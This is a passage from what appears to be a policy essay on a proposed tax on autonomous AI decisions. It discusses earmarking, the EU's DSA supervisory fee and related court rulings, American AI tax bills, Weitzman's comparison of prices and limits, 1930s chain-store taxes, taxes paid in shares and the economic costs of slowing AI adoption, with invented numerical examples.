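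Some of this doesn't need public money. Chan and colleagues expect a market for commitment devices because these devices make deals possible, and private companies already sell escrow services. Companies also have good reasons to build oversight layers, since customers want agents they can correct. But they might leave out controls that cost them money. Social media companies, for instance, have not let users turn down sensational content. Doing so would make their products more pleasant but could reduce advertising revenue.

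Incident reporting is probably the strongest candidate for public funding. Companies may damage their reputations by reporting their own agents' mistakes, and the voluntary databases that now collect AI incidents can't make a government or company respond. Reports from the people and agents that deal with a system may also be the only way to notice harm from a model running on private hardware. These reports would also be useful to a tax office.

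However, the decision tax would itself need agent IDs and reliable records of who approved what. A government would have to build these before it could collect the first payment, so it would have to fund them from other revenue or by borrowing.

### Why a successful tax would raise less

Registers and reporting systems need staff every year, so a tax that would ideally raise "zero revenue", as Avi-Yonah put it in the Marquette Today lecture, is an awkward way to fund their salaries.

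The welfare contractor owed $409,000 under the first invented schedule. If it responds to the tax by handing half of its five million rulings back to caseworkers, it will owe $159,000. Revenue falls by 61%, more than the number of autonomous rulings, because the rulings with the highest rate go first. If the ministry instead divides all five million among five independent contractors, they will owe only $45,000 in total. The tax will have succeeded in spreading out decision-making, but a computing centre that depended on it would lose almost nine-tenths of its income.

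The centre would receive more money if the tax failed to limit concentration. Suppose the ministry has a million more claims to assign. The tax would raise another $100,000 if they went to the dominant contractor, but $9,000 if they went to a new, independent one. An oversight body that depended on this revenue would have a reason to be lenient with the dominant contractor.

The conflict between discouraging an activity and raising money from it is a matter of degree, since few taxes stop an activity completely. Governments have collected large sums from cigarettes for decades while smoking declined. But programmes that rely on the money can suffer. Since 1999 California has charged 50 cents a pack to pay for services for young children. The revenue has fallen as Californians have smoked less, even though children need the services at least as much as before.

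The conflict is mildest when the money repairs the harm that the tax discourages. For example, a tax on wrongful refusals could pay for lawyers for wrongly refused claimants, and if the refusals stopped, nobody would need the lawyers. A public computing centre is a poor match for a decision tax because its electricity bill stays the same when contractors hand rulings back to people.

A government could reduce the problem by saving the revenue from the first few years and spending only the return. At a 4% return, a fund of $50 million would provide $2 million a year. The government could also send the tax to the treasury and pay for the infrastructure from the general budget. Then no oversight body would gain directly from more autonomous decisions, but the infrastructure would have to compete with hospitals and schools for funding every year.

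### The case for and against earmarking

Earmarking would protect the infrastructure from that competition. It lets a public body plan for longer than a year, which matters when a supercomputer takes several years to build. It can also make a tax more acceptable, because people can see what they get for it. In Kritik Bakis' *The Case for Taxing AI* (2025), Kevin O'Neil of the Rockefeller Foundation suggests that AI taxes could pay for open-source models, AI-safety research and a better electricity grid. He compares this to the American petrol tax and to the British television fee, which pays for the BBC.

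The main objection to earmarking is that the revenue from a tax has little to do with how much money a service needs. When revenue is high, the inspectors might have more money than useful work while a hospital lacked funds. An earmark may also add less money than it seems to. If the tax gives a computing centre $50 million, parliament can cut the centre's ordinary grant by the same amount, leaving the centre no better off.

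The American petrol tax is evidence for both sides. From 1956 the Highway Trust Fund gave the federal government a dependable way to pay for most of the interstate highway system, which took decades to build. But Congress last raised the federal tax in 1993, to 18.4 cents a gallon, and didn't link it to inflation. Building costs rose and cars used less petrol, so from 2008 to 2021 Congress had to move about $275 billion from general revenue into the fund to keep it going.

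Electric cars make the mismatch worse because their drivers use the roads but pay no petrol tax. A decision tax could develop the same fault. If the contractor redesigned its agent so that the agent's actions fell just outside the legal definition of an autonomous decision, the contractor would pay nothing towards overseeing it, even though the agent might need as much oversight as before.

### The EU's fee on very large platforms

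The European Union has a charge that avoids part of this problem. Online platforms and search engines above the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users pay the European Commission to supervise them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the method. Each year the Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the next year and divides the whole amount among the services. Before any cap, a service pays

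total cost × (U × T) / (the sum of U × T for all services).

U is 1 for a service with 45 to 55 million monthly users and rises by 0.2 for each further 10 million. T is the fraction of the year in which the service was officially classed as very large.

No company has to pay more than 0.05% of its group's worldwide profit for the previous year. The Commission charges any resulting shortfall to companies still below the cap. Suppose supervision costs €15 million and three companies run one service each. The first has 50 million users, and the others have 100 million each. They would pay €3 million, €6 million and €6 million. If the third company makes a loss, it pays nothing, and the other two divide its €6 million in proportion to their users. They then owe €5 million and €10 million, provided their profits are at least €10 billion and €20 billion.

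The fee is proportional, so a service with twice as many users pays about twice as much. It is too small to make a company want fewer users. The second company in the example pays ten cents per user per year. The cap also exempts an unprofitable company from the fee, however many people it reaches, and makes its profitable rivals pay for its supervision. A decision tax with a similar cap would exempt any operator that lost money while building a dominant position.

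The fee's advantage is that the Commission fixes the total before it divides the bill. If every platform doubled its users, the Commission would collect the same amount as before, unless it expected supervision to cost more. Its budget therefore doesn't depend on how far the platforms spread. The sums are modest:

| Year of charge | Year of supervision | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2024 | €45 million |
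| 2024 | 2025 | €58.2 million |
| 2025 | 2026 | €54.8 million |
| 2026 | 2027 | €42.9 million (estimate) |

The first figure comes from Bertuzzi's *Largest online platforms charged EUR58 million for EU digital rules supervision* (2025), the second from Kroet (2025), and the third from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). According to the Commission's report, every company paid its 2025 fee on time.

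The Commission had more trouble spending the money than collecting it. It forecast costs of €58.2 million for 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it hired people later than planned. It had the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff on this work that year. The European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation of the amount* (2026) puts the cost for 2027 at €58.5 million and plans for 270 staff. The Commission will subtract the €15.7 million left over from 2025, which lowers the platforms' latest bill. Steady funding helps oversight, but hiring qualified inspectors still takes time.

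### The court rulings on counting users

The fee depends on user numbers, but the platforms had counted their users in different ways, and some treated their figures as confidential. The Commission therefore made its own estimates with data from two outside companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. TikTok and Meta went to court. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the platforms' reported numbers and, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*, complained that the outside estimates were flawed.

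In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted that the Commission could use one method for all platforms. The fee depends on each platform's size relative to the others, so a common method helps to treat them equally. But the Commission had attached the method to each company's bill. The court ruled that it belonged in a delegated act, a type of EU rule that the Commission writes after consulting national experts and that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

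On 10 September 2025 the court annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It found no error in the companies' duty to pay, so it kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). The companies therefore didn't get their money back immediately. Both judgments were under appeal in March 2026.

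de la Vega (2025), in *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee*, concludes that the Commission may lawfully rely on outside data. Tar and Newman (2025), in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, point out that the court didn't settle whether doing so was fair. The two readings are compatible, since a regulator can be entitled to use an estimate that turns out to be poor. More cases have followed. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat are challenging the fee, with objections that include the user figures and the use of the whole group's profit for the cap.

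Calculating a decision tax would require far more judgement than counting users. If the tax office scored the impact of AI decisions by a method that legislators had not approved, operators could challenge every tax bill. They would also have more reason to do so, because a tax high enough to discourage concentration has to cost them much more than 0.05% of their profits.

Governments could fund oversight separately from the decision tax. A fee like the EU's, set to match actual costs, would pay for registers, incident reports and inspectors. Revenue from the decision tax would go to the treasury, and nobody's salary would depend on it. Governments would have to give up the promise to pay for shared infrastructure from the tax, but if the tax succeeded and its revenue fell, the office that enforces it could stay open.

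### Where American proposals would send the money

Members of the U.S. Congress have mostly proposed spending AI taxes on jobs rather than on shared AI infrastructure. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* would tax tokens, among other things. Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House on 6 August 2026, with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs.

Under the tax, a company would pay the higher of two amounts. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates as 2% of the value of the company's tokens, or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with related companies. Suppose a company earns $1 billion from AI services and also runs a popular free chatbot, so that the tokens it processes have a market value of $3 billion. It would owe $60 million based on its tokens, rather than $30 million based on its revenue, because the token calculation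 includes free use.

Those rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and they rise as unemployment climbs above that. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* identifies the unemployment measure as U-4, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them. All the revenue would go into a trust fund. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the money would pay for a Work Protection Administration, which would give states, cities, unions, schools and nonprofits grants to create jobs. Thomson Reuters lists childcare, education, healthcare, elder care, housing, scientific research and infrastructure among the uses.

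This design handles the conflict between correction and funding fairly well. The rate and the need for new jobs both stay low if AI causes little unemployment, and both rise if it causes a lot. The match isn't perfect, because unemployment could rise in an ordinary recession while companies bought fewer tokens. The rate would also depend on how many people are out of work, not on how much any AI system decides.

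Other proposals use different taxes for similar purposes:

| Sponsor | Source of the money | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Representative Andrea Salinas | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity for larger data centres | Public lands, affordable housing, hazardous-waste clean-up and infrastructure |
| Senator Ron Wyden | A tax on data-centre operators' gross receipts | Mainly people whose livelihoods AI disrupts |
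| Senator Mark Warner | AI infrastructure | Help for workers and employers |
| Michigan state senator Mallory McMorrow | Tokens in commercial use | Apprenticeships |
| Senator Mark Kelly | Payments from leading AI companies | Worker training and infrastructure such as the electricity grid |

Salinas expects her tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. Wyden's proposal is still a draft, and he has asked the public how to spend the revenue. Warner designed his bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), to avoid "taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly". Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) covers McMorrow's plan.

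Kelly's plan, the AI Horizon Fund, is the closest of these to an infrastructure fund. He proposed it in September 2025 in a policy roadmap called AI for America, not in a bill. But the infrastructure it would fund is mostly what AI companies need from a community, such as electricity and water, rather than computers or open models that the community could use itself.

The job grants in Casar's bill might do more for the decision tax's main aim than a computing centre would. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the grants must pay for jobs whose main duties a person performs. If they extended to benefit offices, a state could hire caseworkers to take over some of the welfare agent's rulings.

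## Whether the tax would spread decision-making power

A decision tax would spread decisions indirectly, whereas hiring caseworkers to take over the welfare agent's rulings would do so directly. The tax would make it less profitable for an operator to control a wide range of decisions, but the operator will keep any that earn more than the tax on them.

In the invented schedule, one impact point represents $1 million in benefits settled, and the top rate is $5 a point. Suppose the contractor's agent decides claims for disability pensions, housing benefit and school meals, which earn the contractor $20, $8 and $3 a point before tax. The contractor would give up school meals, because the tax exceeds the gain, and keep the other two. The agent would still decide who gets a pension or housing benefit, and the treasury would collect tax on those decisions.

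The rate would have to exceed $20 to end the agent's control over pensions. A flat charge per point removes the decisions that earn the operator least, which may not be the ones that carry the most power. In the café model, central control is most valuable where it makes the branches much more productive, so the most centralised systems might be the last to shrink. Some owners also want power for its own sake. Someone who uses a social media feed to sway elections might keep paying the tax after the feed stopped making money.

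Work can also move to a smaller operator. An independent contractor with fewer than 1,000 points pays at most $1 on its next point, so it can outbid the large one when

small contractor's gain − 1 > large contractor's gain − 5,

which means when the large contractor's advantage is less than $4 a point. A small firm that could earn $17 a point from the pensions would win them from the large firm that earns $20. A firm that could earn only $10 would not. How far the tax spreads work among firms therefore depends on the gap between the bands, and on how much better the large systems are.

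Real rates would have to be much higher than the invented ones to shift decisions to caseworkers. In the earlier examples, the contractor earns $10 million a year for work that would cost the ministry $50 million in caseworkers' wages. The ministry saves $40 million, or $4,000 a point, so caseworkers would be cheaper only if the tax exceeded that amount, which is about 800 times the invented top rate. At $1,000 a point, the contractor could double its price to cover the tax and the ministry would still save $30 million. The tax would raise $10 million a year, but the contractor would still make the decisions.

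### Who would bear the cost

The ministry bears all of that tax because its alternative is so expensive. In a competitive market, buyers bear a share equal to

supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

If the price elasticity of supply is 2 and that of demand is 0.5, meaning that a 1% price rise increases the quantity supplied by 2% and reduces the quantity demanded by 0.5%, buyers bear 80% of the tax. When demand elasticity is low, buyers also hardly cut back as the price rises, so the tax would fall most heavily on users in the markets where their response did least to shrink the large systems.

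Faivre and Cen warn that an AI tax could worsen inequality if companies pass it on to poorer users or to smaller firms that build on their models. A tax-free allowance wouldn't fully prevent this. Suppose a credit union buys 10,000 loan decisions from a vendor that makes five million a year. Under the first invented schedule, those decisions add $1,000 to the vendor's tax, which the vendor will probably pass on to the credit union. A bank that makes 100,000 decisions with its own model owes nothing. The credit union could run its own model too, but that would probably cost more than $1,000.

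One advantage of a tax for small firms is that they already file tax returns, as Faivre and Cen point out, whereas they might have to hire specialists to comply with rules written for AI. A decision tax would reduce this advantage, because operators would have to record which decisions a person had really reviewed.

### A price or a limit

If a contractor can afford the tax, the government has in effect sold it the power to decide welfare claims. A legislature could instead set a limit, such as barring any single model from deciding more than 30% of a country's claims.

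In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman compared prices with limits and found that the better choice depends on what officials don't know. Suppose they know how dangerous a large remit is, but not how much the contractor gains from it. The contractor's first point is worth either $20 or $28 to it, with equal probability, and every 1,000 points it holds lower the value of the next one by $2. Officials can charge $12 a point or limit the contractor to 6,000 points.

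If every point does $12 of harm, the tax leads the contractor to stop at the right number of points, either 4,000 or 8,000, where its gain from one more point equals the harm. The limit is too loose when that number is 4,000 and too tight when it is 8,000.

Now suppose that the first 4,000 points do no harm, but after that the harm from each new point rises by $6 for every 1,000 points. The best sizes are 5,500 and 6,500 points. The tax still leads to 4,000 or 8,000, while the limit is never wrong by more than 500. The table shows the average loss compared with the best size:

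| Policy | Same harm from every point | Harm that rises steeply |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of $12 a point | $0 | $9,000 |
| Limit of 6,000 points | $4,000 | $1,000 |

In Weitzman's analysis, a limit is better than a tax when the harm from each additional decision rises faster than the operator's gain from it falls. This is a problem for the decision tax because its supporters argue that the danger from a dominant system grows faster than the number of its decisions, and the faster it grows, the stronger the argument for a limit.

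A progressive tax can do better than either policy. If the rate were zero up to 4,000 points and then rose by $6 for every additional 1,000, the contractor would choose the right number of points in both cases, 5,500 or 6,500. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made this argument in general form in 2002, and it is probably the best theoretical case for a rising rate. But to set the rate, officials would have to know how the danger grows with size, whereas to set a limit they would only have to judge what size is too large.

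Limits have loopholes too. Since 1994, American law has generally barred a bank from buying one in another state if it would then hold more than 10% of the country's deposits. A bank can still pass 10% by attracting customers, and the law makes an exception for rescuing failing banks. JPMorgan Chase already held more than 10% of deposits when it bought First Republic in 2023.

Some kinds of power shouldn't be for sale. Few people would let a company decide criminal verdicts because it had paid a high enough tax. Faivre and Cen's doubts about taxing harms to rights apply here too, and they add that for some victims no feasible payment comes close to the loss. A law that required a person to make the most serious decisions, as Canada's directive does for federal departments, would avoid this problem.

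A price can also weaken people's sense that they are doing something wrong. In an experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, six Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the fine ended. Officials who felt uneasy about unreviewed refusals might stop worrying once their ministry had paid the tax on them. But the fine was small, and companies may respond to costs more predictably than parents do.

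Faivre and Cen accept that companies may treat a tax as a fee and carry on as before. They reply that a government may not want anything as strong as a ban, and that the tax still raises money for oversight. The point about revenue is less helpful here, because the decision tax is mainly meant to change who decides.

### The chain-store taxes of the 1930s

American states once used a similar tax against a different kind of concentration. In the 1920s and 1930s, independent shopkeepers were losing customers to chains, and more than half the states passed special taxes on chain stores. Many charged more per shop as the chain grew. Indiana's 1929 law set these annual rates:

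| Shops in the chain | Tax on each shop in the band |
|---|---|
| First | $3 |
| 2nd to 5th | $10 |
| 6th to 10th | $15 |
| 11th to 20th | $20 |
| 21st and above | $25 |

Lafayette Jackson, who had 225 grocery shops in Indianapolis, owed $5,443 a year in tax. The same number of independent grocers would have owed $675 between them. Jackson sued, and in 1931 the Supreme Court upheld the tax by five votes to four.

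Florida went further and charged higher rates to chains with shops in more than one county. In *Liggett v. Lee* (1933), the court accepted the rising rate but struck down the county rule as arbitrary. Justice Louis Brandeis would have upheld both. He argued that a state could use taxes to restrain large corporations, and that Floridians might reasonably believe that chains were "converting independent tradesmen into clerks". Fifty years later, shop managers at Mrs. Fields Cookies lost their discretion in much the same way.

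The court also accepted much steeper taxes. In 1935 it upheld a West Virginia law that charged Standard Oil of New Jersey about $240,000 a year for 1,003 petrol stations. In 1937 it let Louisiana set its rate by the number of shops a chain had anywhere in the country. The grocery chain A&P owed the top rate of $550 on each of its 106 Louisiana shops because it had about 15,000 shops nationwide. A country that set its decision tax rate by the number of decisions an operator made worldwide would use the same method.

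Chain-store taxes changed how chains organised themselves more than they hurt the chains. Oil companies leased stations to the people who ran them, who then counted as independent dealers but kept selling the company's petrol. This became common enough in Iowa to be called the "Iowa plan". A welfare contractor could respond to a progressive tax on AI decisions in the same way, by licensing its AI agent to fifty local firms.

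A&P closed thousands of small shops and opened supermarkets. It went from more than 15,000 shops in 1930 to about 6,000 in 1941, while its sales rose. One supermarket owed less tax than the five small shops it replaced, so chains had a reason to open larger shops. Cars and lower costs would have favoured supermarkets anyway, so the effect of the tax is hard to isolate. Chains had about a fifth of American retail sales in both 1929 and 1939. They had grown quickly in the 1920s, and the taxes may have helped to stop that growth, but the Depression could also explain why it stopped.

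In 1938 Congressman Wright Patman proposed a federal tax that could have broken up the chain stores. A&P would have owed more than $400 million a year, or about half its sales. Congress never passed it. The chains also fought the state taxes, with support they won from farmers' cooperatives and unions, according to the sociologists Paul Ingram and Hayagreeva Rao, who studied the passage and repeal of these laws. California's voters rejected their state's tax in 1936. The rates that survived were generally ones that large chains could afford.

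### Progressive taxes on profit

Some supporters of corporate income taxes have also wanted to restrain companies' power. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite Avi-Yonah's argument that the tax was meant to limit the influence of managers, who could use company money to sway legislators and regulators. The first such federal tax, in 1909, took only 1% of profits above $5,000, but it required companies to give officials financial information they had lacked. The records from a decision tax might be valuable for the same reason.

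In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for a corporate tax that rose with profit, so that large companies would bear more of the burden. Congress set the rates at 12.5% to 15%, a range too narrow to make a large company break itself up.

The Windfall Trust's modern version would have a wider gap. In its illustration, an AI company with $100 billion in profit might pay 30% or more, and a small family business 20%. The plan would build on the OECD's two-part tax deal. Countries would raise the global minimum tax for large multinationals from 15% to perhaps 25%, which the Windfall Trust estimates would bring in at least $400 billion more a year. They would also let customers' countries tax as much as half of unusually high profits, up from a quarter.

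The second change would redistribute tax revenue between countries. According to the Windfall Trust, Google pays over 80% of its corporate taxes in the United States, where it earns less than half its revenue. The proposal acknowledges that companies would try to split up or shift profits abroad, and that the United States has stalled the existing deal. It argues in response that the plan is long-term, and that a crisis can quickly make unpopular ideas acceptable, as the pandemic did with direct payments to citizens.

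Even a well-enforced profit tax would do little to shrink a system's remit. Suppose the contractor would make $10 million from ruling on every claim and $8 million from ruling on half of them. If the tax takes 20% of the first $5 million and 50% of the rest, the contractor keeps $6.5 million by ruling on every claim and $5.5 million by ruling on half, so it will still choose to rule on every claim. A profit tax can reverse that choice only if it takes all of the extra profit, or if the company can lower its rate by splitting up. A decision tax can reverse it at a much lower rate because it taxes the remit directly.

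A profit tax would still leave the company with less money to lobby and buy rivals. That may matter a good deal for political power, but the agent would keep deciding the same claims.

### Paying the tax in shares

Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that a cash tax gives the public money but no say in how AI companies behave. They would instead make each company issue new shares to a public fund, which would keep the shares and vote them. They prefer a fund to giving everyone a few shares, because most small shareholders don't vote or have too few votes to matter.

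Their 2025 article leaves the tax rate to politicians but rules out giving the government a controlling stake. The tax has to be a one-off because even a low annual rate would eventually give the government control. The US Treasury would define "AI company" and update the definition as companies found ways around it. Officials could also check what companies told investors and customers about their AI, and require large buyers of AI services to report their purchases.

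Paying a tax in something other than money is unusual but has precedents. In 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster businesses paid in shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect companies to argue in court that a tax in shares is an unlawful seizure of property.

Senator Bernie Sanders adopted the idea on a much larger scale in the bill he introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would take half of every company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI chips and other hardware, powerful AI models or advanced robotics. To give the public a share s of a company that has N shares, the company has to issue

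N × s / (1 − s)

new ones. At 50%, a company with 100 shares issues another 100. If it later issued more to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund enough new shares to keep the public's stake at half. Companies that also have other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business first.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that the fund would initially be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that each year would provide about $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that the proposal is also meant to provide money for housing and other public needs.

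A seven-member commission would vote the shares and put representatives on each company's board. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. The members would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Their board representatives could pursue these goals even at other shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for it.

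The measures that Moon and Boudreaux developed at RAND show how much power this would give the commission. With half the votes, it would be part of every majority and would need only one other shareholder to form one. If the commission made its own decisions by majority, just four people could block any shareholder vote at every leading American AI company, though they would be much more accountable than today's owners.

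Critics see this as a transfer of power to the state. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that companies would use their government ties to win contracts and keep out competitors, and that other directors might vote with the government's representatives out of fear. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate rival companies, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this rule when every representative has the same goals. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* raises a similar concern about the commission's reach.

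Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, reply that the commission would be independent, like the Federal Reserve, with strict rules on conflicts of interest. The U.S. Senate bill would require the commission to publish its votes at least quarterly, and would let the president dismiss members only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. These safeguards are worth having, but the Supreme Court has recently narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal. If the president could fire the commissioners at will, the bill would give one person a great deal of influence over AI.

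Bearer-Friend and Polcz's original plan for a minority stake would carry less of that risk. A public fund with 10% of the votes could ask awkward questions and join other shareholders, but it couldn't block much alone. A smaller stake would also do less to address their complaint that the public has no say.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated an even weaker measure, in which leading AI companies would each give the US government 5% of their shares, according to a Financial Times report described in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. A company with 100 shares would issue about five more. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect such voluntary stakes to come without voting rights, and fear that companies would get weaker regulation in return. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, similarly suggests that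 Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation.

A tax in shares also targets different companies from a decision tax. The welfare contractor earns $10 million a year, far below the bill's threshold, and it only rents its model. The commission could vote on who runs the company that developed the model but not on how the contractor uses the model, so claimants would still be subject to the same agent.

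### The cost of slowing AI down

Korinek and Lockwood's objection to taxing computing power for revenue also applies to taxing AI decisions. It follows from a standard result that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971. They showed that, under certain conditions, a government that wants revenue should tax what people consume and avoid changing how firms produce.

In the welfare example, the agent costs the ministry $2 a ruling and a caseworker costs $10. With a tax of $5 a ruling, the ministry keeps the agent and the treasury collects the $5, so each ruling still uses only $2 of resources. With a tax of $9, the ministry goes back to caseworkers. The treasury then collects nothing, and each ruling uses $8 more in resources, which comes to $40 million a year for five million rulings.

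Supporters can reply that, for this money, a thousand people would again make the decisions, and no single fault could spoil every decision. The extra cost is 0.4% of the benefits at stake, which many voters might accept. Diamond and Mirrlees assumed that production does not harm outsiders, whereas supporters of the decision tax want it because they think concentrated power harms them. But the 0.4% excludes the cost of slower decisions, and the tax would be much harder to defend if the agent were also more accurate than the caseworkers.

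Faivre and Cen write that an AI tax could weaken a country's economy if companies invested less in research or moved their data centres, patents or profits abroad. Relocation is a smaller problem for a tax on rulings about people in the country, because the claimants stay where they are. Slower adoption is a bigger problem, because a firm that operates only at home would pay more for automated decisions than its foreign rivals, even if no company relocated.

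A progressive rate also reduces the reward for building a better system. Suppose a start-up improves its agent enough to win another 1,000 points' worth of claims. At $5 a point, it owes $5,000 more, which is unlikely to affect its plans. At $4,000 a point, it owes $4 million more and may decide not to improve the agent. The higher rate would discourage useful improvements along with concentration, while the lower rate would have little effect on either.

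Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that their tax would delay AI progress, both by making investment less attractive and by giving the public a chance to slow risky projects. They consider this delay a smaller problem than the harm AI already does, and they think investors are enthusiastic enough about AI to keep investing despite a tax. But that enthusiasm is for the leading developers, and a tax might put a contractor with thin profits out of business.

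Faivre and Cen conclude that these problems don't rule out a tax, but that it should be narrow and adjustable. A government could start with a low rate, raise it gradually and exempt uses that turn out to be beneficial. Tax offices already have auditors and collection systems. In the United States, a tax bill can also pass the Senate by a simple majority under a special budget procedure, while most other AI bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster.

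Exemptions would also attract lobbyists. Faivre and Cen cite evidence that companies that lobby more tend to pay lower effective tax rates, and warn that a weakened AI tax could protect dominant companies and shift costs to smaller ones. The operators with the largest remits would gain the most from an exemption. If the welfare contractor persuaded legislators to exempt "essential public services", the tax would still apply to its smaller rivals in lending and hiring, and the contractor would keep deciding every welfare claim in the country.
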